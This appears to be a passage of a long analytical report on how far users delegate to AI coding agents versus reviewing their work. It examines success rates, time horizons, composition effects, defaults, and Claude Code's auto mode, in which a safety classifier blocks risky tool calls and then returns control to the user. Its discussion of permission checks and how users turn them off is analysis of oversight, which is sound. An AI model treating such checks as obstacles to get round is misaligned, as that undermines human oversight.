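The augmentation answers do not show how many respondents want to supervise AI. Anthropic's category includes people who want to collaborate with AI on meaningful work, people who want their careers to still matter, and people who hope that new industries will create jobs. Someone could hope for all of these things and still be glad to stop checking an AI's work. The respondents were also regular Claude users, and about 30% of them worked in computing or mathematical jobs.

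People who used Claude in more automated ways were also more optimistic about how AI would affect their autonomy at work over the next year, so handing over tasks doesn't necessarily feel like losing control of one's job. But people who are already enthusiastic about AI may delegate more, and Anthropic says it can't fully rule out that explanation.

Of these methods, only the laboratory experiments both hold outcomes equal and make people pay for control, but they use quizzes and invented projects. Surveys cover real tasks, but respondents give up nothing by saying they want control, and their answers depend on how good they think AI is. Usage logs record choices with real consequences, but they mix the wish for control with every other reason for staying involved. An AI company could come closer to meeting both conditions on real tasks by running a pricing experiment on its own product.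 It could pick tasks on which human review has been shown to make no difference, tell users so, and offer randomly chosen discounts for letting the agent run without review. The discount at which people stopped reviewing would measure how much they value control, beyond the time that reviewing takes.

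## Capability limits as an explanation of low delegation

People may supervise AI simply because its unreviewed work fails too often. Review then raises the chance of correct work (q − p in the delegation rule) by enough to be worthwhile even for people who place no value on control. Anthropic, however, argues that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". If Anthropic is right, poor quality can't fully explain supervision, though the rest could still be due to product defaults, fear of blame or mistaken beliefs.

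### How success falls with task length

For the January 2026 index report, Appel and colleagues had Claude read about a million chat conversations and a million API records from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated whether each task succeeded and how long a person would have needed to do it without AI. The researchers then averaged these estimates for each occupational task.

Through the API, the success rate fell from around 60% on tasks under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. A line fitted to the data crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, the success rate fell much more slowly, and the fitted line reaches 50% only when extrapolated to about 19 hours.

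Overall, Claude judged 67% of chat tasks and 49% of API tasks successful. Appel and colleagues suggest that chat users do better because they can clarify, correct mistakes and split a long job into steps. If so, the 18-point difference is a rough indication of how much human involvement adds. In the earlier worked example, an 18-point gain would make review worth $27, compared with its $10 cost. But chat and API users bring different tasks, and an API record may show only one step of a longer job, which Claude could mistake for a failed task.

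Claude was also judging its own work. The researchers compared its chat ratings with a human's, but only on a small set of conversations users had submitted as feedback. A transcript can show that Claude wrote a function, but it often won't show that the function broke something the next day, so the true success rate of unreviewed work may be lower.

Users also choose which tasks to bring to a model. Appel and colleagues note that if people avoid tasks they expect the model to fail, the measured success rate will overstate what the model can do across all tasks. Poor capability reduces delegation most on the tasks people avoid, and those are missing from the data. A better model might not raise the measured success rate, since users may respond by bringing harder work.

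OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers work that the company's own researchers gave to coding agents. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

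These researchers readily use AI. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. In an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. If they still supervise tasks that take several hours, a failure rate above one half is enough to explain why.

### The argument for an overhang

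Anthropic set out the opposing argument in February 2026, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Much of it relies on the length of "turns" in Claude Code. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted by the user. The argument has these steps:

1. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. These are turns at the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds.
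2. The increase was smooth across model releases.
3. If capability alone determined how long Claude worked, turn length would have jumped at each release.
4. Other causes therefore contributed, such as growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product, and existing models could have done more than people were asking of them.
5. On the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate doubled from August to December, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3.
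6. In outside tests, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a human nearly five hours, far longer than even the longest turns.
7. Models can therefore handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

### What the longest turns show

The median turn lasted around 45 seconds throughout, and nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed fairly stable. Anthropic says this is to be expected while many inexperienced users are joining, because they give Claude less latitude. But many short turns may also come from small requests that take 45 seconds or less. There is an overhang only if users could have delegated more, and turn length doesn't show whether they could.

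Turn length also doesn't measure the quality of the work. A 45-minute run that ends in broken code raises the figure as much as one that ends in working code. The long turns show that Claude could keep going for 45 minutes, but not that users could safely have stopped checking it.

The smooth increase in turn length is evidence against capability as the only cause, but capability could still be the main one. Suppose a new model is much better from its first day, but each user takes several weeks of trying bigger jobs to find that out. Turn length would then climb gradually, even though the new model caused the whole increase. There would be an overhang in the meantime, but only because users were still learning what the model could do.

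After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic offers two possible reasons. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people coming back from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Both are plausible, but they weaken the evidence from the earlier rise. If a change in users and projects could shorten the longest turns, a different change could have lengthened them in the autumn. The peak in early January also came right after the holidays.

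According to the newsletter Latent Space, the same chart shows a dip when the user base doubled and a rebound when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February. One rebound proves little, particularly when so many new users were arriving, but we would expect a rise when a new model is released if capability were limiting delegation.

### Fewer interventions

The figures from inside Anthropic fit the capability explanation at least as well as they fit an overhang. Claude succeeded more often, and people intervened less. The delegation rule predicts fewer interventions when p rises, even if people feel the same about control. To show an overhang, Anthropic would need evidence that staff kept intervening where it no longer helped, and the average of 3.3 interventions doesn't show how many were necessary. Claude also judged which tasks were hardest and whether each task had succeeded.

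Anthropic examined why users interrupted Claude Code in a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 7% of interruptions came from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code, which is the category closest to a wish for control. Anthropic used Claude to infer these reasons from the sessions, and the published list omits the less common ones. Even so, the results suggest that people mostly interrupt to improve the work.

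Anthropic's researchers know the models well and have strong reasons to use them, yet they seem to have stayed closely involved. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed the company's internal data from August to October 2026. Staff told METR that research still advanced mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

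### Five hours of human work and 42 minutes of running time

The five-hour figure for Opus 4.5 is its "50% time horizon", a measure that METR researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and runs an AI agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people took. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

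Anthropic compares METR's time horizon of about five hours with the longest Claude Code turns, which last about 42 minutes. The horizon measures how hard a task is, while a turn measures how long Claude runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent working seven times as fast would finish a task that takes a human five hours in about 43 minutes, and the apparent gap would disappear. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, and says in a footnote that it doesn't try to reason across them. Yet its main text concludes that together the figures suggest models can handle more latitude than people give them.

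The comparison also depends on the success rate required to count a task as "handled". The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. At seven times human speed, 27 minutes of human work takes about four minutes. By the 80% standard, the longest turns in Claude Code went well beyond what the model could do reliably. The conversion is crude, but it shows that whether a model has an overhang can depend on the success rate chosen.

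METR's figures have since changed a good deal. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the estimate for Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

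METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came with a new set of tasks, some much longer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that the longest tasks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and similar models can complete would take a person about a working week. This is the latest figure, but it is second-hand. Using it would make the gap in Anthropic's comparison look much larger, a week against 42 minutes, but the units would be no more comparable.

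In the new tests, models also showed weaknesses in work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In notes on the limits of the time horizon measure, METR (2026) also puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times below those for software.

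Real jobs seem to be harder for AI agents than benchmark tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Naam is arguing against forecasts of very fast progress, but his estimates are closer than METR's to the choice users face, because they come from work that people delegated.

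### Why 80% may not be enough

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success doesn't address reliability. The delegation rule shows why reliability matters for supervision. As before, correct work is worth $50, an error costs the chooser $100, and review costs $10. This example also assumes that control has no value and that review catches and fixes half of all failures.

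| Right unreviewed | Right after review | Value of full delegation | Value of supervised use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | −$25.00 | $2.50 |
| 80% | 90% | $20.00 | $25.00 |
| 90% | 95% | $35.00 | $32.50 |

If the AI's success rate without review is 50%, using its work unreviewed is worse than not using the AI. At 80%, using the work unreviewed is better than not using the AI, but reviewing it is better still. This person should stop reviewing only when the rate passes about 87%, and the threshold is higher if errors are more harmful. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that mistakes are penalized in very few of METR's tasks, though they are in many real jobs.

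An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks are safe to hand over. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could identify the reliable third in advance could safely stop reviewing those tasks. If she reviewed them anyway, there would be a real overhang on them. But if she can't identify them, each task seems to her about as likely to fail as to succeed, so it is sensible to review them all.

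### What people believe AI can do

People delegate based on how likely they think the model is to succeed, so delegation can change even when the model hasn't. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. Users whose sessions showed a higher share of automation gave higher estimates of the share of their work tasks that AI could do entirely on its own, both now and in a year.

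Anthropic offers two explanations and doesn't choose between them. People who hand over whole tasks may learn what AI can complete, or people who already think AI can do their work may be more willing to hand it over. If they do learn from delegating, what they learn may be inaccurate, because someone who never checks the answers finds out only about mistakes that cause trouble later. Heavy delegators could therefore have more experience of AI and still overestimate it.

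Some differences in belief may also reflect real differences in the work. People with at least 15 years' experience thought AI could do a smaller share of their tasks than people in their first year did, by roughly 10 percentage points. Anthropic suggests that experienced workers may rely on knowledge that is hard for AI to imitate. If so, the model's p is actually lower for their jobs, and they are right to delegate less.

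The same report shows that how much people delegate doesn't depend only on the model. Among sessions using Anthropic's Sonnet models, Claude Code users gave Claude 0.26 points more autonomy, on the five-point scale, than people using chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent product for office work. Capability could still explain this difference, because an agent that can run its own tests may do better work than the same model in a chat window.

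### Evidence that would isolate capability

A model release offers a natural test because it can raise the model's capability overnight while people's wish for control stays the same. A researcher could follow the same users on the same kinds of tasks for some weeks before and after the release, with prices and default settings unchanged. She would record how much they reviewed and have someone other than the model check the accuracy of the unreviewed work. If review fell soon after the release, and fell most on the tasks where the model had improved most, greater capability would be the likely reason.

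A slower fall in reviewing would be harder to interpret, since users might be learning about the new model or growing more comfortable with AI. To separate belief from actual quality, the company could give the new model to a random half of users without announcing it, and ask all users how likely each answer is to be right before they decide whether to review it. If users with the better model reviewed less only as their estimates rose, that would show they were responding to quality as they discovered it.

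Anthropic's turn data don't provide this test because they compare all sessions at different dates, and the users and tasks changed over that time. Anthropic also found that auto-approval rises with experience, but that finding compares users by how long they have had the product, not before and after a release. Anthropic is well placed to run the test because it can link a user's sessions in Claude Code.

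OpenAI's spending data are a somewhat better test of this explanation, because they cover one organisation over a few months. In September, OpenAI (2026) reported that its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day by mid-August. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed that spending had plateaued at around $150 a day before climbing steeply from late July, and guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a better model led people to use agents much more. But the median researcher may not be the same person from month to month, and someone who runs four times as many agents may still check each one's work as closely as before.

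## How the mix of tasks and users moves the share

An average can change because different people or tasks enter it, even if nobody behaves differently. This is called a composition effect, and it can influence any of the published delegation figures. Those figures include a conversation only if someone brings a task to an AI, uses a product that the researchers sample, and is still using it when the researchers collect the data.

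### What gets into the record

Usage data don't include tasks that nobody brings to an AI. In its research on labor market impacts, Anthropic compares the tasks that language models could in theory do with those it sees people doing with Claude. It estimates that models could do 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs and 90% of those in office and administrative jobs. Only 4% of US employees work in computing and mathematical occupations, but tasks from those occupations made up 35% of Claude's chat conversations in February 2026.

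The automation share also leaves out people who avoid AI altogether. A lawyer who refuses to use AI on her case files may want control more than anyone else in her firm, but she doesn't lower the share, because she has no conversations to count.

The automation share can also fall when people use AI for more tasks. Suppose a worker uses Claude for two of her regular tasks, with one conversation each, and hands both over completely. Her automation share is 100%. If she then starts collaborating with Claude on six more, also with one conversation each, her share drops to 25%, although she still hands over the same two tasks.

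Some automated work happens where the AI provider can't see it. Anthropic interviewed 58 business customers for *Working with AI* (November 2026). Of 100 pieces of internal software that firms had built with AI, 80 automated manual work, according to a Japanese summary by HeadTopics. If a clinic has Claude write a program that matches insurance payments to invoices, Anthropic's records may show a few sessions in which an employee and Claude built it. The program may then do the matching every night without calling Claude, so that work doesn't appear in the records.

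Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also leaves out some delegated work. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, but excludes "headless" runs, in which Claude works from a single prompt with no conversation, often as part of an automated pipeline. Anthropic says the non-interactive use it excludes is a substantial share of activity. People are probably least likely to be watching during these runs, and the more a team automates its coding this way, the less of that coding the study includes.

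### Work that moves between products

Anthropic found that as coding moved from chat to the API between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks rose by 14% in the API and fell by 18% in chat. The automation share can fall in both products after such a move, even if people automate the moved work more than they did before.

Suppose chat and the API have 100 records each. In chat, 40 are coding conversations with an automation share of 60%, and the other 60 have a share of 35%, for an average of 45%. The API's average is 75%. Half of the coding then moves to the API, where people automate it slightly more, at 65%. Both averages fall, chat's to about 41% because it lost work that was more automated than the rest, and the API's to about 73% because the work it gained is less automated than the rest. Yet the automation share across the two products rises from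 60% to 60.5%.

The real data may not fit this example. Anthropic calls the coding that left chat "augmentative". If that coding was less automated than the remaining chat use, chat's automation share rose when it left.

The mix of work also explains part of the higher autonomy in Claude Code. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic attributes about a third of the 0.37-point gap with chat and Cowork to differences in what people produce with each product, and the rest to people delegating more in Claude Code on the same tasks.

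### A lower total when both groups delegate more

Suppose an agent has two kinds of users. Experts fully delegate 40% of their sessions at first and 50% later, while novices' rate rises from 10% to 15%. Meanwhile many novices join, and experts' share of all sessions falls from 60% to 30%.

| | Experts delegate | Novices delegate | Experts' share of sessions | Total delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
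| Earlier | 40% | 10% | 60% | 28% |
| Later | 50% | 15% | 30% | 25.5% |
| Later, with the earlier mix | 50% | 15% | 60% | 36% |

An analyst who saw only the total would think people had become slightly more cautious, even though both groups had become less cautious. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

She can correct for it by holding the mix fixed. If experts had stayed at 60% of sessions, the later total would have been 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 15% = 36%. Delegation therefore rose by 8 points with the mix held constant, and the change in mix then lowered the total by 10.5 points. She could also apply the later mix to both dates. The earlier total would then be 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%, so delegation rose by 6.5 points. The first estimate is larger because experts increased their delegation by more than novices did, and the earlier mix gives experts more weight.

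The total share can also hide growth in the amount of delegated work. If experts had 600 sessions at both dates and novices went from 400 to 1,400, the number of fully delegated sessions rose from 280 to 510.

Fixed weights keep the mix constant only if the groups contain similar users at both dates. If the earlier novices were programmers trying a new tool and the later ones are hobbyists, the mix has changed even if novices are held at 40% of sessions. The analyst also can't adjust for differences she hasn't recorded.

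In Anthropic's June survey, women made up 12% of the respondents whose usage Anthropic could examine, and their automation share was 7.3 points lower than that of men in similar occupations. If women became 30% of a similar group of users and nobody changed their habits, the average automation share would fall by about 1.3 points.

### School terms, weekends and new users

Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of chat conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The school calendar was partly responsible. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's March report, puts the fall in coursework at 12 points in countries where most students were on break and 5 points elsewhere. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements had also just attracted first-time users, who used Claude less for coursework and more for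 personal matters.

Over the same period, chat's automation share fell by one point, from 45% to 44%. The shift from coursework to personal use could have caused this by itself. If the automation share were 20 points higher for coursework than for personal use, moving seven points of use from coursework to personal use would lower the overall share by 1.4 points. If it were 20 points lower for coursework, the same shift would raise the overall share by 1.4 points, and the observed drop would mean that automation had fallen by an average of 2.4 points within types of use.

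The mix also changes within a week. Personal use accounts for around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. Anthropic's earlier reports each sampled seven days, so each included a whole weekend. But a one-week sample can still fall during a school holiday or just before a deadline. On April 14, the day before US tax returns were due, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

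In Claude Code, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. Changes in auto-approval or turn length over those months may partly reflect this change in tasks.

### Counting tool calls instead of jobs

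For its February 2026 study of agents, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API, and nearly half were for software engineering. Software engineering's share of jobs may be different, because some jobs take more calls than others. If a coding job takes 20 tool calls on average and other jobs take five, coding can account for half of the calls but only a fifth of the jobs. Anthropic acknowledges that its sampling over-represents long workflows, such as those with repeated file edits.

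In the study of 400,000 coding sessions, each prompt led to about ten actions on average, but about 2% of sessions averaged more than 100, and one in 2,300 averaged more than 500. In a sample of actions, a session with 500 actions per prompt counts as much as 50 ordinary sessions with the same number of prompts.

Counting calls instead of jobs can also make supervision look rarer than it is. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Suppose people give agents 80 simple jobs that take five calls each and 20 complex jobs that take 80 calls each. If those rates hold, the average rate of human involvement is 71% when each call counts equally and 83% when each job counts equally.

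The average by call is useful for estimating how much of agents' work involves a human. Counting jobs or people makes more sense for learning what people choose, because someone decides how to supervise a job, not each of its 80 calls separately. Both figures would still depend on Claude's classifications, which sometimes showed human involvement where there was none. They would also miss any review customers do in their own systems.

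### Experience and delegation

Anthropic's findings on experience seem to conflict. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. In chat, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to give Claude a task and take the result. Business Data Solutions gives the March report's figures as 29.4% directive conversations for the longer-term users and 38.1% for newer ones. With feedback loops included, the automation share was 41.5% for longer-term users and 49.8% for newer ones.

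However, users can auto-approve Claude's actions without using it directively. A programmer could discuss a design with Claude for an hour and let it edit files without confirmation throughout. The extra back-and-forth in longer-standing users' chats also came with only slightly less autonomy, which averaged 3.40 for them and 3.42 for newer users.

Experienced Claude Code users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they actively monitor the agent instead of approving each step. That is plausible, since someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing approval and has less need to interrupt. But Anthropic adds that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. They may also give Claude more to do in each turn. If turns became twice as long, the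 interruption rate per turn could nearly double even if people paid no closer attention.

The gradual rise in auto-approval may reflect growing trust, as Anthropic suggests, but it could also occur if users who auto-approve less gradually stop using the tool. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. To reach 750 sessions in that time, someone had to average about five a day. People who use a coding agent that much may have been unusual from their first session.

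For example, suppose that among 100 new users, ten heavy users auto-approve a constant 42% of their sessions and the other 90 a constant 18%. If each has the same number of early sessions, the average starts at 20.4%. As the lighter users leave or fail to reach higher session counts, the average rises to 42%, even though no user's behavior has changed. New users also began with manual approval as the default. Anthropic has since changed that default on several plans, as *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes.

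### Learning, early adopters and survivors

Some evidence suggests that people learn with experience in chat. Claude judged conversations with longer-standing users successful about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrow tasks, and 4 after Anthropic also adjusted for the model, type of use and country. These users may have learned that they get better results by working through a task with Claude, which would explain why they give fewer one-off instructions.

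But those adjustments were for success, not directive use, so the difference in directive use could still come partly from different tasks. The tasks with the newest users included writing haikus and suggesting food for a party, while those with the longest-standing users included revising manuscripts and startup fundraising. Revising a manuscript usually takes several requests, but writing a haiku may take only one.

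The broad split between work, personal use and coursework probably can't explain the whole 8.7-point difference. The share of conversations about work was 7.3 points higher among longer-standing users. Even if the directive share were 30 points lower in work conversations than in the rest, that would explain only about 2 of the 8.7 points. Differences between narrower tasks could explain more.

Early adopters may also have been different from the start. Anthropic's chat sample comes from one week, so everyone with more than six months' experience signed up before August 12, 2025. Comparing users within the sample therefore cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of joining early. Samples from other weeks would help, but models and products change between samples. A user's time on the product equals the sample date minus the sign-up date, so a steady trend in any one of these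 three can look like a combination of trends in the other two.

Differences between countries also complicate the early-adopter explanation. According to Anthropic, early adopters still dominate in poorer countries, where fewer people use Claude. If early adopters tended to be less directive, we might expect less automation in those countries, but Anthropic finds more, even after adjusting for the tasks people bring. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because early adopters there may have started using Claude only recently.

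Survivorship bias could affect the chat comparison too, because Anthropic can't observe people who signed up a year ago and no longer use Claude. If people who gave single instructions got poor results and left, the remaining users would seem to have learned to collaborate, even if they had always done so.

Experienced users may also use different products for different work. Suppose someone starts by doing everything in chat, then uses Claude Code for the coding she can delegate and keeps chat for drafts and decisions. Her chat use becomes less directive, and she auto-approves more in Claude Code. This would fit both of Anthropic's findings even if she wants to supervise each kind of work as much as before. There is no direct evidence yet for this explanation, but Anthropic could test it because its June survey linked respondents to their sessions across chat, Cowork and Claude Code.

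The chat and Claude Code findings on experience also come from people who joined at different times. The experienced chat users signed up before mid-August 2025, while the Claude Code data include only people who signed up after September 19. If both studies date sign-up the same way, nobody could be in both experienced groups.

### Knowing the work and knowing the tool

Experience with a product also differs from expertise in a task. An accountant on her first day with Claude Code may know which rules a payroll script must follow. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Claude rated each user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale. A prompt in a novice session typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in an expert session.

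Much of that difference disappears after adjusting for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model. Each step up the scale then goes with 9% more actions, which compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% before adjustment. So experts seem to give Claude more to do per prompt, but a large part of the raw difference may come from the tasks they bring. The adjustment could also remove too much of the difference, if people take on more valuable work because of their expertise.

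Claude also inferred expertise from the same sessions, partly from how precise users' directions were and what they asked Claude to verify. A precise request may let Claude do more before it has to stop, even if the user isn't an expert. And experts didn't necessarily hand over the important choices. Across all sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. An expert may get a long chain of actions from one prompt because she has already decided what the result should be.

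Researchers have to follow the same people over time to learn how experience changes a given user. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) did this for Anthropic's employees in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* and found that each person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This method removes the effect of fixed differences between people, but the study measured output rather than supervision, and employees may adopt a tool just when they have more work that suits it.

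A study could follow everyone who joins Claude Code in a given month, including those who later quit, and record how often each person auto-approves similar tasks over successive sessions. It could then compare the early auto-approval rates of people who stayed and people who quit. If those who stayed had higher rates from the start and those rates never changed, learning would not explain the curve. If their rates rose, the researchers would still need to compare people who joined in different months, because a new model or default setting can change everyone's behavior at once.

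## Defaults, product settings and employer mandates

People often keep whatever arrangement they start with, so a record of their choices may mostly show what a seller or an employer chose for them. The best-known evidence comes from *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001), a study of a large US company that changed how employees joined its 401(k), an employer-run retirement savings plan. Employees originally had to sign up, but from April 1998 the company enrolled new hires automatically unless they opted out. Participation was 86% among employees hired under the new rule, compared with 49% among those hired in the year before, even though the earlier group had had longer to join.

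The company also set a default contribution of 3% of pay, invested in a money market fund, for employees who made no choice. A substantial fraction of the automatically enrolled employees kept both defaults, although few earlier hires had chosen that combination. Madrian and Shea attribute this pattern to inertia and to employees taking the default as investment advice. An analyst who saw only the enrolment records might have concluded instead that the newer employees cared more about retirement and were unusually averse to risk.

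### Adding a default to the delegation rule

The delegation rule can include defaults if we write G for what a person gains by delegating instead of supervising:

G = c − θ − (q − p)(V + λH).

Let G be how much a user gains by delegating instead of supervising, and let s be the effort and attention it takes to change the setting. If supervision is the default, the user delegates only when G is greater than s. If delegation is the default, the user delegates unless G is below −s. A user whose G lies between −s and s keeps whichever default the product has.

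In the earlier example, reviewing cost $10 and was worth $12, so this person loses $2 by delegating. Suppose changing the setting would take $3 worth of effort. They supervise if the product asks for approval by default, but delegate if it runs unattended by default, because avoiding a $2 loss isn't worth $3 of effort. Their usage record therefore depends on the default, even though their opinion of the AI and their wish for control are the same in both cases.

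Switching costs also change the limits that a choice puts on θ, the value of control. Without them, anyone who supervised in this example had a θ of at least −$2. With a $3 switching cost, someone who supervises because the product started that way could have a θ as low as −$5, but someone who supervises after turning off an unattended default must have a θ above $1. Choices against the default are therefore much better evidence than choices that follow it.

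The example treats the task as a one-off. Someone who loses $2 on every task by keeping the default would recover the $3 effort of switching on the second task, so effort alone shouldn't keep a regular user on the default for long. In Claude Code, changing the mode takes a single keyboard shortcut. If defaults matter there, it's probably because users don't think about the setting or because they read the default as the maker's advice, which can change their beliefs about the AI. In the example, a user who took a new default to mean that unreviewed work was right 93% of the time, rather than 90%, would delegate even if switching took no effort.

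### Claude Code's new default in August 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the original default, which required the user's approval for every file write and shell command (an instruction to the operating system), as deliberately conservative. In auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as risky. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude can't make progress, the product goes back to asking the user. The change to auto mode came in stages.

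| Date in 2026 | Change | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|
| March 24 | Auto mode available as a preview | Team plan first |
| July 10 | Auto mode generally available | All Claude Code users |
| August 7 | No more charge for the tokens the classifier uses | Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans |
| August 14 | Auto mode becomes the default for new sessions | Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October | Auto mode becomes the default in most other Claude apps | Pro, Max and Team plans |
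| Later, after notice to administrators | Auto mode becomes the default | Enterprise plan |

A rise in sessions without human approval after August 14 would be weak evidence that people's preferences had changed. Many of the people in those sessions will have opened the program without choosing that setting. Anthropic also added an automated check to unattended sessions, which previously had none unless the user had found and turned on auto mode. In Anthropic's tests, the check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. If it works, it lowers the expected harm of not reviewing, so people could reasonably delegate more with the same preferences as before.

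A researcher could still use the staggered dates to measure the default's own effect, by taking the change on the plans that switched in August and subtracting the change over the same weeks on Enterprise, which hadn't yet switched. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose the share of sessions without human approval rose from 40% to 70% on the Team plan and from 30% to 35% on Enterprise. The Enterprise increase suggests that about five points of the Team plan's 30-point increase would have happened anyway, and that the default caused the other 25.

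On those invented numbers, 45% of Team sessions would have run without approval under either default, 30% kept human approval even under the new default, and 25% followed the default. Only the first two groups provide much evidence of what users want, and administrators will have chosen some of the settings in those groups.

The comparison relies on the two kinds of plan having moved in parallel if Anthropic had left the default alone, and there are several reasons to doubt that:

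- Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier on the August plans a week before it changed their default, so a lower price and a new default arrived almost together.
- Enterprise administrators could already make auto mode their organisation's default, and some did.
- People who reached Claude Code through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock needed an extra setting to use auto mode until version 2.1.207, according to Anthropic. That version came out after mid-July, so auto mode may have become easier to use in the comparison group at about the same time.

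Records of the permission mode can also mislead. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that, in recent versions, scripted runs with no mode set start in "Manual". There may be no one present to approve calls, and the program blocks any call that needs approval unless someone has allowed it in advance. An analyst who counted these runs as supervised would mistake automated pipelines for cautious users.

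It would be especially informative to compare people who signed up just before August 14 with those who signed up just after, since they resemble the pension study's two groups of new hires. The choices of people who had already set a different default would also be especially informative. Anthropic asks many of them once whether they want to switch to auto mode, and keeps their setting if they decline. This is closer to an active choice than anything else in the rollout, though the question proposes only auto mode. Anthropic's announcement doesn't report their answers, or usage by plan before and after the change, and no published study appears to have made the comparison.

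### Users who had already loosened their settings

Many users loosened the default permissions themselves. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking. 5% had a rule allowing any command, and another 43% had one allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad in practice. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Some 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with checks off.

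This is the best evidence in the records that the rise in unattended running did not come only from a product decision. These users acted against the default, so by the logic above, delegating must have been worth more to them than the effort of switching. The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, which suggests that part of any increase after August 14 would have come without Anthropic's help.

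That growth needn't mean that attitudes were changing. A rule stays in the settings file once someone has written it, so the share of users with a rule can keep climbing as long as more users write one. With half of users still lacking a rule, a constant 2% of them adding one each week would raise the share by about five points in five weeks. The 62% includes everyone who had ever loosened a setting, even once. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a fairly small number of heavy users could account for most of it.

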